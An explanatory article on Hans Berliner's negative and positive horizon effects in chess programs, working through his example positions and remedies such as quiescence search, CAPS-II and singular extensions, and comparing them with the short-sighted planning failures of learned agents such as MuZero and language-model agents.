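# Berliner's negative and positive horizon effects and the short-sighted failures of learned planners

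## How planners look ahead and why they must stop

The horizon effect is an error that a planning program makes because it looks only a limited number of steps ahead. Hans Berliner, a chess champion and computer scientist, named it in his 1973 paper *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, which argued that nobody could extend the best chess programs of the day to master strength. He split the effect into two forms. In the negative horizon effect, a program makes damaging diversions that only delay a loss it cannot avoid. In the positive horizon effect, it takes a gain too early, when it could have had the gain in a more effective form later.

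Berliner wrote about programs that judged positions by rules people had given them. Many planning agents now learn to judge through training, and they make short-sighted mistakes too. Comparing their mistakes with those of the older programs requires terms from chess programming and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.

### Searching a game tree

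A game tree represents the ways a game could continue from a given position. That position is the root, and each legal move is a branch leading to a new position with branches of its own. A ply is one move by one player, so a three-ply search covers a move, the reply, and the answer to the reply. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) credits Arthur Samuel with introducing the term in his work on machine learning.

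In a small enough game a program could follow every branch to the end and work out whether each position is won, drawn or lost. A chess program has to stop earlier and estimate, and the usual tool is a static evaluation: a score for a position, computed without looking any further. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, offered a rough one as an illustration. It adds up points for each side and takes the difference:

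$$\text{score} = \text{White's points} - \text{Black's points}$$

A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts for 200 points, so checkmate outweighs everything else. Each side loses half a point for every weakness in its pawn structure and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move. A positive score favours White.

The program chooses a move by minimax, which assumes that White will steer towards high scores and Black towards low ones. Shannon drew a two-ply tree in which White has three moves (call them A, B and C) and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine final positions, each with a score. The lowest score is +1 after A, −7 after B and −6 after C. Black will pick the lowest each time, so those are the values of White's three moves, and White plays A. One of the replies to B may lead to a much better position for White, but Black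 would not choose it. In a deeper tree, the program works back from the last ply to the root, alternating between the minimum and the maximum.

### Why the search stops, and what goes wrong there

Shannon also worked out why a program cannot search to the end of a game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves per side gives about 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. A machine that examined one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

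Alpha-beta pruning lets a program search deeper by skipping branches that cannot change the result, but the search still grows exponentially with depth. In Shannon's tree, once the program has scored A at +1 and found one reply to B that scores −7, it can drop B without looking at Black's other replies. Marsland puts the average at about 35 moves per position, so a full search reaches 42,875 final positions at three ply and about 1.8 billion at six. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning cuts the six-ply search to 85,749 final positions. In this best case, the program can search roughly twice as deep with the same computation. The best programs of 1974 reached about five ply, according to *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), the doctoral thesis that contains a later version of his 1973 paper.

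So the search has a horizon, a depth at which it stops looking ahead and estimates the rest. Berliner pointed out that because the program computes every term of its score at the horizon, anything the static evaluation cannot detect there has no influence on the choice of move. In his simplest example, White is a rook behind and can take a rook with the queen, which levels the material but lets Black take the queen. With Shannon's piece values, a one-ply search scores the capture at 0 and any quiet move at −5, so it picks the capture. Black then takes the queen, and the score falls to −9.

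The program's arithmetic is correct, but it applied its score in the middle of an exchange, and Shannon had already warned that such scores are meaningless. He proposed a crude test of stability that checked whether a piece was attacked by a less valuable one, whether it had more attackers than defenders, or whether a check was available. He suggested following each line until none of these conditions held, with a minimum of two moves and a maximum of about ten.

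Chess programmers turned this into quiescence search, a narrow extra search at the horizon, usually of captures, so that the program scores only settled positions. In Berliner's example, the extra search would include Black's capture of the queen and return −9, so White would leave the rook alone.

The extra search has to stay narrow, or the number of positions would explode as it does in the main search. Marsland describes versions that range from searching only the moves of a single exchange to searching all captures and all replies to check. Ideally, the search would also include selected checks and the advance of pawns close to promotion, but programs often examined those only in simple endgames. None of these categories includes a quiet move that traps a piece without capturing anything.

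A program with quiescence search therefore runs two searches under different rules, a broad one down to the horizon and a narrow one past it. Berliner traced the horizon effect to the boundary between them. The program can sometimes order its moves so that a problem occurs just after the broad search ends, where the narrow search does not look for it.

### Planning with rewards

Reinforcement learning covers more problems than board games, including many without an opponent. At each step the agent is in some state, which is the information it has about its situation, and it takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which can be anything from a lookup table to an elaborate search. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, and the agent's task is to maximize it. Chess fits this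 description if every move earns 0 except the last, which earns +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Often the return gives later rewards less weight. A discount factor γ, a number up to 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it lies in the future:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 9. A low discount factor can look like a short horizon from outside, but the discount factor is part of the goal, since it sets how much later rewards are worth, while the horizon limits the calculation. An agent with γ = 0.5 that takes a small reward now over a larger one much later may be pursuing its goal well. Someone who judges it by the undiscounted total will still call the choice short-sighted, so the judgment depends on which total is used.

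A value function estimates the total future reward from a state. It does the same job as static evaluation in a chess program, but its estimates are learned. The planner looks some steps ahead, adds up the rewards it predicts along the way, and uses the value function to estimate the reward after that. In one common way of learning these values, the agent plays many games and, after each move, shifts its estimate for the earlier state a fraction of the way (the step size) towards its estimate for the later one. If it estimated a 50% chance of winning from one position and estimates 90% from the next, a step size of 0.1 raises the first estimate to 54%. Over many games, information about how games end spreads back to positions far from the end.

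An accurate value function should make a planner's horizon less dangerous. With a perfect one, the planner could look one step ahead and never make a mistake, because the estimate would already include everything beyond the horizon. Real value functions have errors, though, and errors in the estimates at the horizon directly affect which action the planner chooses.

In receding-horizon replanning, the agent makes a plan of fixed length, carries out only its first part, then plans again with the full length. A chess program does this when it searches five ply, plays one move, and searches five ply again after the reply. *When to Refine* (2026), a study of planning for visual control tasks, describes a general scheme in which the agent plans *H* chunks of action and executes up to the first *K* before it looks at the world again. In the study's main setting *K* equals *H*, so the agent carries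 out all 25 commands of a plan before making another. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) also plans 25 actions at a time but executes only five in its main setting. Frequent replanning gives the agent more chances to correct itself, but it also keeps moving the end of the plan further away, and the agent never reaches the last step of most plans.

### Four designs of learned planner

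A learned planner is an agent that chooses each action by considering future ones and that learned its evaluation, model or whole decision process in training. The evidence covers four designs.

Tree search with a trained value network is the learned planning method most similar to the chess program. MuZero, the Google DeepMind system introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), searches a tree of predicted futures. It uses one trained function to predict the next internal state and reward, and another to suggest moves and estimate value. Its horizon is at the tips of the tree, where it stops searching and relies on the value estimate. The depth is uneven because the search extends promising branches further, and it grows with the computing budget, which an engineer sets. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that the average depth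 in Go is about 1 with 1 simulated line per move, about 15 with 400, and about 30 with more than 10,000.

A network can also plan within its own activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing an action. The standard example is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no built-in search procedure or explicit model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They conclude that the network does all three.

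Researchers have to measure this network's horizon. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to read planned box movements from the network's activations. The classifiers predicted movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Bush and colleagues see a strong likeness to a search that runs forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues think, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. If they are right, the network may have no separate point at which it stops looking ahead and scores the position, which is where Berliner located the problem in chess programs.

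A controller that plans through a learned model of the world has the plainest horizon of the four. The model predicts how a compressed version of a camera image will change under a sequence of actions, and the controller looks for a sequence that brings the prediction close to an image of the goal. In *When to Refine*, the score is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, with nothing added for what happens afterwards. The designers choose the length of the plan, which is 25 actions in both *When to Refine* and the work of Bansal and colleagues.

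The remaining design is the language-model agent, which reads a description of its situation, usually writes out some reasoning, and names its next action. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this reasoning amounts to taking whichever action scores best at the current step. No setting fixes how far ahead such an agent looks, and the length of its written reasoning is a poor guide to that distance. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports that models playing four-in-a-row wrote out deeper lines of play but chose moves as if they had considered only the shallow ones.

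Internal measurements also suggest a short horizon, at least for precise plans. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models count digits and say whether the total was odd or even. Classifiers applied to a model's internal state predicted the answer little better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy exceeded 90%.

### Myopic failure

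A myopic failure is a choice that looks best over a short span but is worse over the whole task. Wang and colleagues built test cases called myopic traps, in which the action that scores best at the current step leads to a worse overall result. Suppose one action gives a reward of 3 now and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing now and 10 two steps later. An agent that compares only immediate rewards takes the 3. We can call this a myopic failure only because we know the 10 was available; a bad result alone doesn't show that the choice was myopic. An agent may also do badly because its model of the world is wrong about the next step, which is a different fault.

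The definition covers more than Berliner's two effects. The agent that took the 3 missed a consequence beyond its horizon, but it was not putting off a loss, and it could not have had the same 3 later in a better form. Berliner's categories also presuppose a program that stops at a known depth and scores what it finds there. That description fits the world-model controller fairly well, MuZero loosely, and the Sokoban network and the language-model agent perhaps not at all. Do two categories made for fixed-depth chess programs classify the failures of these agents?

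## Berliner's two effects in his own chess positions

Programmers ran into the delaying form of the horizon effect two decades before Berliner named it. In the early 1950s Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher, wrote a draughts program for an early Manchester computer. It counted one point for an ordinary piece and three for a king, and it usually searched three ply. Link reports in *Programming ENTER* (Computer Conservation Society, *Resurrection*, 2012) that the program sacrificed all its pieces when its opponent was about to get a king. The scoring may explain this, since a new enemy king lowers the program's score by two points and a sacrificed piece lowers it by only one. Because captures are compulsory in draughts, a sacrifice can also delay the new king by a move. In response, Strachey made the program search further whenever one of the last two moves had been a capture.

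Berliner lists Strachey, Richard Greenblatt and Atkin's group at Northwestern University among those who had seen examples of the problem, and also cites his own 1970 paper. Greenblatt, whose chess program was the first to attract wide attention, had already tried to counter the problem by searching the best line two ply further. Berliner wrote that the complete phenomenon had never received a name. This was nearly right, but according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Gary Boos, who worked on a program called Mr. Turk, had complained in 1971 of an "Ostrich Effect" in fixed-depth searches, including Northwestern's.

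Berliner thought the literature had reported the negative form and largely overlooked the positive one. Later writers sometimes omitted it too. Marsland's definition of the horizon effect, from two decades later, covers only moves that delay a loss.

Berliner explained both horizon effects with chess positions. In modern notation, the letters a to h name the board's columns, or files, and the numbers 1 to 8 name its rows, counted from White's side. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, and a move without a capital letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, and three dots mark a move by Black.

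### Giving up material to delay a loss

Berliner says the negative horizon effect occurs when a program creates "diversions which ineffectively delay an unavoidable consequence" or makes "an unachievable one appear achievable". His main example illustrates the first.

White has a bishop on a4, and a black pawn on b5 attacks it. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then Black plays ...c4, attacking it with a second pawn and leaving it no escape. Any competent player sees that the bishop is lost. Berliner supposes that White is a program that searches three ply and then runs a quiescence search limited to captures.

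The program first looks at 1.Bb3 c4 followed by any White move. After these three ply, the quiescence search finds that Black can take the bishop. The program then tries 1.e5, a pawn move that attacks Black's knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, which is fine for White. Black does better to capture the pawn with 1...dxe5, and then White plays 2.Bb3. The search has reached its horizon again, but this time no capture wins the bishop. Black's ...c4 would be the fourth ply, and the quiescence search never tries it because it captures nothing. The program scores the line as the loss of one pawn and plays 1.e5.

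After Black takes the pawn, the program searches again and finds the bishop still in trouble. It now has another diversion, because Black's pawn has left the d-file and White's rook can take the bishop on d7. The line runs 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, and once more ...c4 falls just past the horizon. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells the example and gives the same moves. With Shannon's piece values, and supposing that White gets nothing for the bishop in the end, the sums are:

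| What White gives up | Score at the horizon | Score once the bishop falls |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bishop | −3 | −3 |
| A pawn first (1.e5) | −1 | −4 |
| Then a rook for a bishop as well (2.Rxd7) | −3 | −6 |

When the program considers the rook sacrifice, the pawn has already gone, so it compares −3 with −4 and gives up the rook. (White can in fact get a pawn for the bishop by capturing on c4. That makes the second choice a tie on Shannon's values, and smaller terms in the score would have to settle it. Berliner had no doubt that a program would try the sacrifice.)

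We can put the error more generally. Suppose the coming loss costs *L* and a diversion costs *c*. At its horizon the program compares −*c* with −*L*, and it chooses the diversion whenever *c* is smaller than *L*. The real comparison is between −(*L* + *c*) and −*L*, so the diversion is always worse. On the next move, *c* is a loss common to every line, which means it drops out of the comparison, and the program makes the same choice afresh. After *n* diversions the total is

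$$L + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$$

Each diversion must give up less than *L*, but the total loss is limited only by the number of diversions available. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind. The Chess Programming Wiki reproduces a position from Marsland in which Black can push four pawns, one after another, into the path of a bishop that attacks the black queen. White takes each pawn, which uses up eight ply, so a search of that depth may still score the queen as saved.

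Berliner worked out what a typical program would do in the trapped-bishop position but did not report running one. Friedel tried something similar on the CC Sensory 9, a popular chess computer of 1983. White had a king and a bishop. The machine, playing Black, had pawns that were ready to win the game and a knight stuck on h1, where White could take it immediately. Taking it loses, because Black's king then goes to d4 and supports the pawns. Friedel instead played 1.Kf3, moving away from the knight.

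The machine's winning move was 1...Ke5, but its search now found that White could go back with 2.Kg2 and win the knight. So it played 1...c4, a pawn sacrifice that pushed the capture past its horizon. Two moves later it gave away another pawn with 3...b3, and the game was a draw. According to Friedel, the machine would have won easily if White had taken the knight at the start, because it would then have had no reason to sacrifice pawns to delay the capture.

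These cases show that the definition requires the loss to be unavoidable against good play. If some other move would have saved White's bishop, 1.e5 would still be a bad move, but White's main mistake would be missing the defence. The diversion must also leave the program worse off. A program that gives a harmless check before it loses a bishop is no worse off, and against a fallible opponent it may even gain from the delay. We can therefore test for the effect by comparing the final result with the result of accepting the loss at once.

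For both forms, Berliner also requires that the program detect something during its regular search and then respond to it badly because of how it evaluates positions at the horizon. In the bishop example, the program had found the loss in its first line. He thought this made the horizon effect more insidious than ordinary lack of depth, since it can lead a program to "ignore certain truths that it has already discovered". A program that lost its bishop without ever finding the threat would not be showing the negative effect.

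### Taking a real gain too early

Berliner also defines the positive horizon effect in two parts. In the first, the program "prematurely grabs at a consequence" that it could impose on its opponent later "in a more effective form". In the second, it adjusts the timing of its moves so that, through improper quiescence, "some unachievable effect appears to have been achieved". The first part is more distinctive, and Berliner gives two examples of it.

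The clearer example is an endgame. White has a bishop, a knight, and a pawn on d6, two squares from becoming a queen. Black has a knight that can capture on d7. A three-ply search finds 1.d7. If Black ignores the pawn, it becomes a queen, so Black takes it with the knight, and White's knight takes back. White has traded a pawn for a knight, a gain of 2 points on Shannon's scale.

White would then have to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which Berliner calls a formidable task. He points out that White has a much better plan, 1.Be5 followed by 2.Bd4. Black can't prevent this plan, which forces the pawn through without letting Black give up the knight for it. Queening the pawn gains 8 points instead of 2 and makes the win far simpler. But the pawn needs two more moves after the bishop reaches d4, so it can't become a queen before White's fourth move, the seventh ply. In a three-ply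 search, the program therefore compares a gain of 2 points with a gain of 0 for the quiet bishop move.

The other example involves an open file, a column with no pawns, which is valuable because a rook can move along it freely. White can open the h-file at any time by capturing a pawn with check. A three-ply program whose evaluation rewards control of open files will open it immediately. White captures, Black recaptures, and White plays Rh1. At the horizon, White's rook is the only one on the file. On the next move Black replies ...Rh8, and most of the advantage disappears.

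Berliner recommends 1.Rh1 before opening the h-file. Black cannot stop White from opening the file later. If Black captures White's pawn instead, the resulting black pawn on the h-file will be as hard to defend as the file was. If Black answers 1...Rh8, White can play 2.Rh2, which makes room for the other rook to join in. A human player might know the maxim that one shouldn't open a file until one is ready to use it.

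The program rejects 1.Rh1 because of where its search ends. After 1...Rh8 White captures with check on the third ply, and the quiescence search adds Black's recapture. The file is open, but both sides have a rook on it, so the score is lower than in the line where White opens the file first. Berliner doubted that programmers could fix this by adding the maxim as a rule. Deciding when one is "ready to use" a file requires judging how play will develop, and even good human players get it wrong.

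A strict positive effect therefore requires that the gain remain available if the program waits, and that it be worth more later. Berliner argues for both conditions in each example. If Black could have used the extra time to stop the d-pawn, winning the knight at once would have been correct. If waiting had led only to the same gain, taking it early would have done no harm. Chess has no discount factor, so a later win is worth as much as an early one. In a task with discounting, the later gain must still be larger after the discount.

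Establishing these conditions is harder than recognizing a delayed loss, which usually still happens in the game, where anyone can see it. After a premature gain, the better version never happens, so someone has to work out that it was available. This takes a short analysis in the endgame, but the open-file position requires a judgment about the value of two rooks on a file, and another strong player might think the difference was smaller than Berliner did.

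At the end of his thesis, Berliner turned the premature gain into a test. He suggested that a program would be ready to face good human players when it could recognize a chance to win material and deliberately delay taking it because the win would still be available later and might be bigger. Leaving the material alone isn't enough to pass the test, since a program that failed to detect the win would do the same.

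### Results that only appear to be achieved

The rest of each definition describes an illusion. An unachievable consequence appears achievable in the negative form, while an unachievable effect appears to have been achieved in the positive form. These illusions are nearly the same, so the two categories overlap.

In the example Berliner classifies as the positive effect, the program plays White and searches five ply. Its score rewards putting a knight on e5, a strong central square, but Black can always answer with ...d6, and the pawn drives the knight away. So the program first exchanges a pair of pawns and then a pair of rooks before playing Ne5. The exchanges take four ply and the knight move is the fifth. Black's ...d6 would be the sixth, and the quiescence search leaves it out because it isn't a capture.

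After Black's first reply, the program's search reaches two ply further and shows that the plan fails. By then the program has exchanged the pawns and can't undo the exchange. Berliner calls this a commitment made for nothing, but he doesn't say that the exchange itself leaves White worse off.

The mechanism is the same as in the trapped-bishop position. In both, the program fills its search with moves that force a reply, until the quiet pawn move that would defeat the program's plan (...c4 against the bishop, ...d6 against the knight) falls just beyond the horizon. The knight position could even be described as a negative effect, since the program makes diversions to delay the expulsion of its knight. The bishop position could just as naturally be called positive, with the program trying to achieve a safe bishop when none is achievable.

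Berliner's later discussion offers a way to tell the two effects apart. He says that in the negative effect, the program has detected something undesirable, and its search makes this seem to go away or seem less serious than it is. In the positive effect, it has detected something desirable. This distinction classifies both positions sensibly, because White already has a bishop to lose and doesn't yet have a knight on e5 to gain from.

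Whether a program is avoiding a loss or chasing a gain depends on a starting point that the program doesn't use. Minimax only compares scores. If we added 3 to the score of every final position, the program would choose the same moves, but "losing the bishop" would have become "failing to gain 3 points". In chess we can take the present position as the starting point, since the material balance doesn't change until somebody captures something. An agent that collects rewards at every step may have no such obvious starting point, and then the same choice can be described either way.

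The strict conditions are less fragile. White will lose the bishop whatever it plays, but it can leave the knight where it is and lose nothing, so the knight position isn't a strict negative effect. Nor is it a strict positive one, because White can't keep a knight on e5 now or, as far as Berliner's analysis goes, later. The knight position belongs to a separate group, in which the program pursues a gain that doesn't exist.

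The one-ply example in which White's queen takes a rook and Black then takes the queen belongs there too. Berliner calls it an elementary instance of the horizon effect and doesn't assign it to either form. It involves no manipulation of timing, since White isn't putting off a loss and the rook is no more available later than it is now. Searching one ply deeper removes the mistake.

### What Berliner thought caused them

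The abstract of Berliner's 1973 paper attributes the horizon effect as a whole to an interaction between the static evaluation and the rules for ending the search. His thesis describes the causes in more detail, and they don't correspond neatly to the negative and positive effects.

Berliner blames the negative effect on the mismatch between the regular search and the narrower quiescence search. He argues that the effect would disappear if both searches followed the same rules. He gives essentially the same explanation for the knight on e5, although he counts that as a positive effect.

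For the open file and the d-pawn, Berliner says that the tree search is usually not to blame. The program lacks the knowledge that a gain it has found may be available in a better form, and it has no method for finding out. In the endgame, he suggests that knowing White can attack the black knight might be enough. He adds that nobody could fault even a five-ply search for missing the right plan.

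This is convincing for the d-pawn. White really does win 2 points with 1.d7, and no quiescence search would reduce that gain. A search of seven ply or more could in principle find the queen, but the programs of the day could not search that deep, so they would have needed knowledge to find it.

Berliner's explanation fits the open-file position less well. Black's ...Rh8 comes on the fourth ply, just past the horizon, and it is a quiet move, which a search of captures ignores. Searching one more ply would show that White's control of the file doesn't last, so opening it would look much less attractive. The program would still need knowledge to see why it should keep the option of opening the file and bring up the other rook. But part of its mistake is the same illusion as in the knight position, so the example mixes a premature gain with an unreal one. The endgame is therefore the only one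 of Berliner's five positions that shows only a premature gain.

Berliner also noticed that adding knowledge to a program can make its play worse, because each new term in the evaluation gives the program something else to maximize at the horizon. A program that counted only material would have no reason to exchange pawns and rooks for the sake of a knight on e5, or to rush to open the h-file. Both errors occur because the evaluation correctly rewards central knights and open files but doesn't measure whether these advantages will last. Berliner thought that programs often threw away winning advantages this way, by taking whatever gain their evaluation could detect before it had time to grow. He reports this as an observation and doesn't count how often it happened.

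The same chapter describes short-sighted play that Berliner didn't attribute to the horizon effect. In one position, White can force checkmate in 19 ply by sacrificing the queen and playing nine more moves. A former world champion found this while playing 20 games at once, and Berliner believed that 99% of masters would solve it. In a five-ply search, the sacrifice loses the queen and gains nothing in return. The program would miss the checkmate because it is too far away, not because the program delayed a loss or took a gain too soon.

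Another position is an endgame in which White is a pawn ahead. The program moves its king to e3, the most central square it can reach, because its evaluation favours a central king. On the next move it has nothing better than stepping back to d2 or f3. White could win easily by moving the king round the edge of the position, through a3, to attack pawns that Black can't defend with other pawns. Berliner compared the program to a climber who has reached the top of a small hill and can only go down, and he blamed the failure on the lack of a global strategy.

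## What remedies in chess programs showed about the two effects

If a remedy removes one of Berliner's effects and leaves the other, the two probably have different causes. Chess programmers tried many remedies over the decades, but they wanted stronger play and rarely measured the two effects separately. We can therefore learn more about the causes by working out what each remedy would do in Berliner's positions than by looking at the programmers' results.

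### Searching the best line further

In the simplest remedy, Greenblatt's program searched each new best line two ply further to check whether the advantage was still there. In the trapped-bishop position, 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 looks best in a three-ply search. The extension adds 2...c4 and another White move. The quiescence search then finds that Black can take the bishop, so the program drops the line.

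Having the move is usually an advantage, so scores swing between odd and even search depths. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, therefore suggests extending searches in multiples of two ply, which keeps the same player moving last.

Berliner objected that the extension catches only threats that take one move to carry out. If Black needed two quiet moves to trap the bishop, the two extra ply would include only one of them, and the bishop would still look safe. He thought programmers hadn't noticed because their programs played at a level where two-move threats were rare. He believed that moving the horizon could not deal with the effect adequately.

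Berliner didn't apply Greenblatt's extension to his positive examples, but we can. In the knight position, the extra two ply are ...d6 and the knight's retreat, so the program no longer has a reason to exchange pawns and rooks first. In the open-file position, they include ...Rh8, which shows that part of White's gain isn't real. But the extension doesn't reject the early promotion attempt, because two more ply after 1.d7 Nxd7 2.Nxd7 confirm that White has won a knight for a pawn.

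Greenblatt's extension corrects false scores at the horizon, including some that Berliner classed as positive effects. It doesn't help when a gain is real but premature. This suggests two different causes, which, as in Berliner's own account, don't correspond to his division into negative and positive effects.

### Berliner's cures and CAPS-II

Berliner proposed two remedies for the negative effect. One was to use the same rules in the regular search and the quiescence search. The other was to record every undesirable consequence the program found and investigate it again at the horizon. With a record of the ...c4 threat, the program in the trapped-bishop position would try that move again at the end of the 1.e5 line and find that the bishop was still lost.

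To prevent the early promotion, Berliner wanted the program to judge what the pawn could earn separately from counting material. He compared the pawn to money in the bank, which the program shouldn't spend until it has looked at the ways of spending it. If the evaluation credited White with more than the 2 points gained by 1.d7 for having a pawn that Black can't stop, the quiet bishop move would score higher and the program would wait. This works without searching deeper, but it depends on the credit being right. If the credit were as large as the value of a new queen, the program would gain nothing by promoting the pawn.

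Berliner wanted programs to check whether every term in the evaluation had settled, not only material. For example, a program that penalized a bishop for being shut in by its own pawns should try to find out whether the bishop could get out. He accepted that practical limits on depth or time would remain, but expected the resulting errors to be orders of magnitude smaller.

Berliner's program CAPS-II (Chess As Problem Solving) put part of this into practice. Since the quiescence search had to stay narrow, he narrowed the regular search to match. CAPS-II generated moves for particular purposes, such as attacking a piece or meeting a threat, and its trees had an effective branching factor of 1.5 to 3. It could regularly search to 10 ply, about twice the depth of its best rivals.

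When a line lost material, CAPS-II used a component called the Causality Facility to pass a description of the loss back up the tree. The program used this description to check whether the latest move had caused the loss and to generate moves that might prevent it. In one famous opening trap, it searched only nine positions before finding that the obvious capture loses and concluding that no later improvement would save the capture.

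Berliner compared CAPS-II with TECH, a program that searched exhaustively, on 200 problems from the book *Win at Chess*, with five minutes for each. CAPS-II solved about 47%, a few percentage points more than TECH. TECH solved every problem with a solution one or two ply deep, and none that needed six or more. CAPS-II missed some at every depth, but it solved 24 of the 81 problems at six ply or deeper. (Deep Thought, a chess machine of the late 1980s, later solved 297 of 299 positions from the same book.)

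CAPS-II also played two games against TECH, which was searching only three ply, and lost both, despite using about six minutes per move to TECH's 20 seconds. The second game provides some direct evidence about the horizon effect. TECH moved a bishop to b5, where a single pawn move, ...c6, attacked both the bishop and a knight. It chose the same move when searching five ply, scoring both pieces as safe because its main line ended with a queen check after which Black had no profitable series of captures. Berliner notes that CAPS-II did not make this error. It won a piece, and later another, but then lost the game through unrelated faults in how it set its expectations and evaluated moves.

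This is only one position, and White could have avoided the loss by leaving the bishop where it was. It shows that CAPS-II could detect a false score at the horizon, but not that it would avoid wasting material to delay an unavoidable loss. The program also had almost no positional knowledge, so it could not be used to test Berliner's ideas about open files or central knights.

CAPS-II could still settle for too small a gain in material. In one test position, White's queen couldn't safely take a rook because a bishop check would then win the queen. White could win by first pushing a pawn to block the bishop's diagonal, but CAPS-II took a different pawn and missed the larger gain. Berliner called this a kind of myopia and blamed the program's inability to remember why a tempting move had failed and what would have to change for it to work. He suggested that such records, which he called lemmas,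 could also describe the conditions under which a player keeps control of an open file. The mistake resembles a premature gain, although Berliner doesn't say whether the better win was still available after White took the pawn.

Berliner conceded that CAPS-II played worse than his earlier, conventional program. CAPS-II tested his remedy for the negative effect only on a small scale and did not test his remedy for the positive effect.

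### Extra depth for checks and forced moves

Most other programmers kept the two separate searches and tried to fix the problems at the boundary between them. One approach was to include more moves in the quiescence search. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess program trained with deep reinforcement learning, says that the choice of moves is debated and that including too few leaves "reduced forms of the horizon effect". These searches usually have no depth limit and stop when they run out of suitable moves. This works for captures, because each one removes a piece, but quiet moves can continue almost indefinitely. Marsland thought the methods of 1991 were reasonably effective but handled forks and threats of checkmate poorly. Some commercial programs instead calculated the result of each exchange directly and did well without any quiescence search.

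Programmers also extended the search by one ply for each check in a line. Checks are useful for delaying a loss because the opponent has to respond, and many checks give up nothing. A check and its reply use two ply, so the one-ply extension restores half that depth.

Singular extensions apply the same idea to any forced move. Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu introduced them in 1988 and used them in the chess machines ChipTest and Deep Thought. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Singular Extensions* traces the idea to a 1986 game between the programs Bebe and Lachex. The programs followed a long line in which each side had only one good move on each turn, and neither could determine who would come out ahead until they had played most of it.

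The rule extends the search of a move that is much better than all the alternatives. To find such a move, the program searches the alternatives to a reduced depth and checks only whether any of them scores within a set margin of the best move. Suppose the best move scores +3 and the margin is one point. If no alternative reaches +2, the best move is singular, and the program searches it again to a greater depth.

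The rule should help with delaying sacrifices, since the opponent's only good reply is often to take the piece. When White gives up a rook for the bishop on d7, Black has to recapture. The rule would make the program search that line more deeply, which could bring ...c4 back within the horizon.

With the early promotion, however, the rule might favour the wrong move. Black's capture on d7 is forced, so the line that wins a knight gets the extra depth. After the quiet 1.Be5, Black can't stop White's plan and may have several replies that are about equally bad. If so, none would be singular, and the better plan would get no extra depth.

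The measured results don't isolate either effect. According to the wiki, the first paper on singular extensions by their inventors reported encouraging results in tactical positions. Anantharaman (1991) evaluated a list of extension rules in Deep Thought. In the newsgroup discussion *Singular extensions*, Komputer Korner (1998) relays a journal's report that Anantharaman had found no net benefit from singular extensions, because the work of detecting singular moves offset the gain from extra depth. Robert Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, replied that this applied to sets of tactical problems. He said that in one real game, the Deep Thought team's machine had found the win of a piece ten full moves before Cray Blitz did.

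Other tests suggest that the extensions overlap. Beal and Smith (1995) tried several rules alone and in combination on a fixed set of positions, counting how many positions the program had to search. Singular extensions helped a great deal when added to a fixed-depth search, but did harm in a program that already had extensions for checks and recaptures and used null moves, in which the program tests a position by letting one side pass.

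Hyatt later tested the program Stockfish 1.8 with and without its version of the rule. Posting as bob in *Singular Extensions*, he reported a gain of about 4 Elo points in fast games, with a margin of error of about the same size, after some 30,000 games for each version. In a smaller run of slower games, the gain was 18 points, with a margin of 8. An 18-point advantage means an expected score of about 52.6%. Stockfish used a restricted form of the rule, so the tests don't show how much Deep Thought gained. But Hyatt, again as bob, wrote in *ELO value of TTSE?* that Hsu and Campbell had told him their original estimate was much too high. Another programmer in the Stockfish discussion reported a large benefit in the program Komodo, so the rule's value may depend on what else a program does.

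A program can also gain rating points by finding its own attacks sooner, even if it still gives away pawns to delay a loss. To measure the negative effect, someone would have had to count the wasted delaying moves with and without the extension.

### Berliner's forecast and the growth of depth

Berliner predicted that programs whose computation grows exponentially with search depth "will never attain the Master level of play". He pointed out that chess programs had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, and that searching two ply deeper took about 20 times as long. In his experience, a master had to look 14 or more ply ahead at least once a game. Going from five ply to 14 at that rate would take about 700,000 times as much computation. He also cited recent tournaments, in which programs that searched only selected moves had done better than programs that searched them all.

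That evidence was already out of date. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, reports that by 1973 computers were fast enough for Northwestern's Chess 4.0 to win by searching every move to a fixed depth, with a quiescence search at the end. In 1980 Belle, running on special hardware, convincingly beat the selective program Chaos in a playoff for the computer world championship. Marsland considered this perhaps the best evidence yet that searching deeper could more than make up for missing knowledge.

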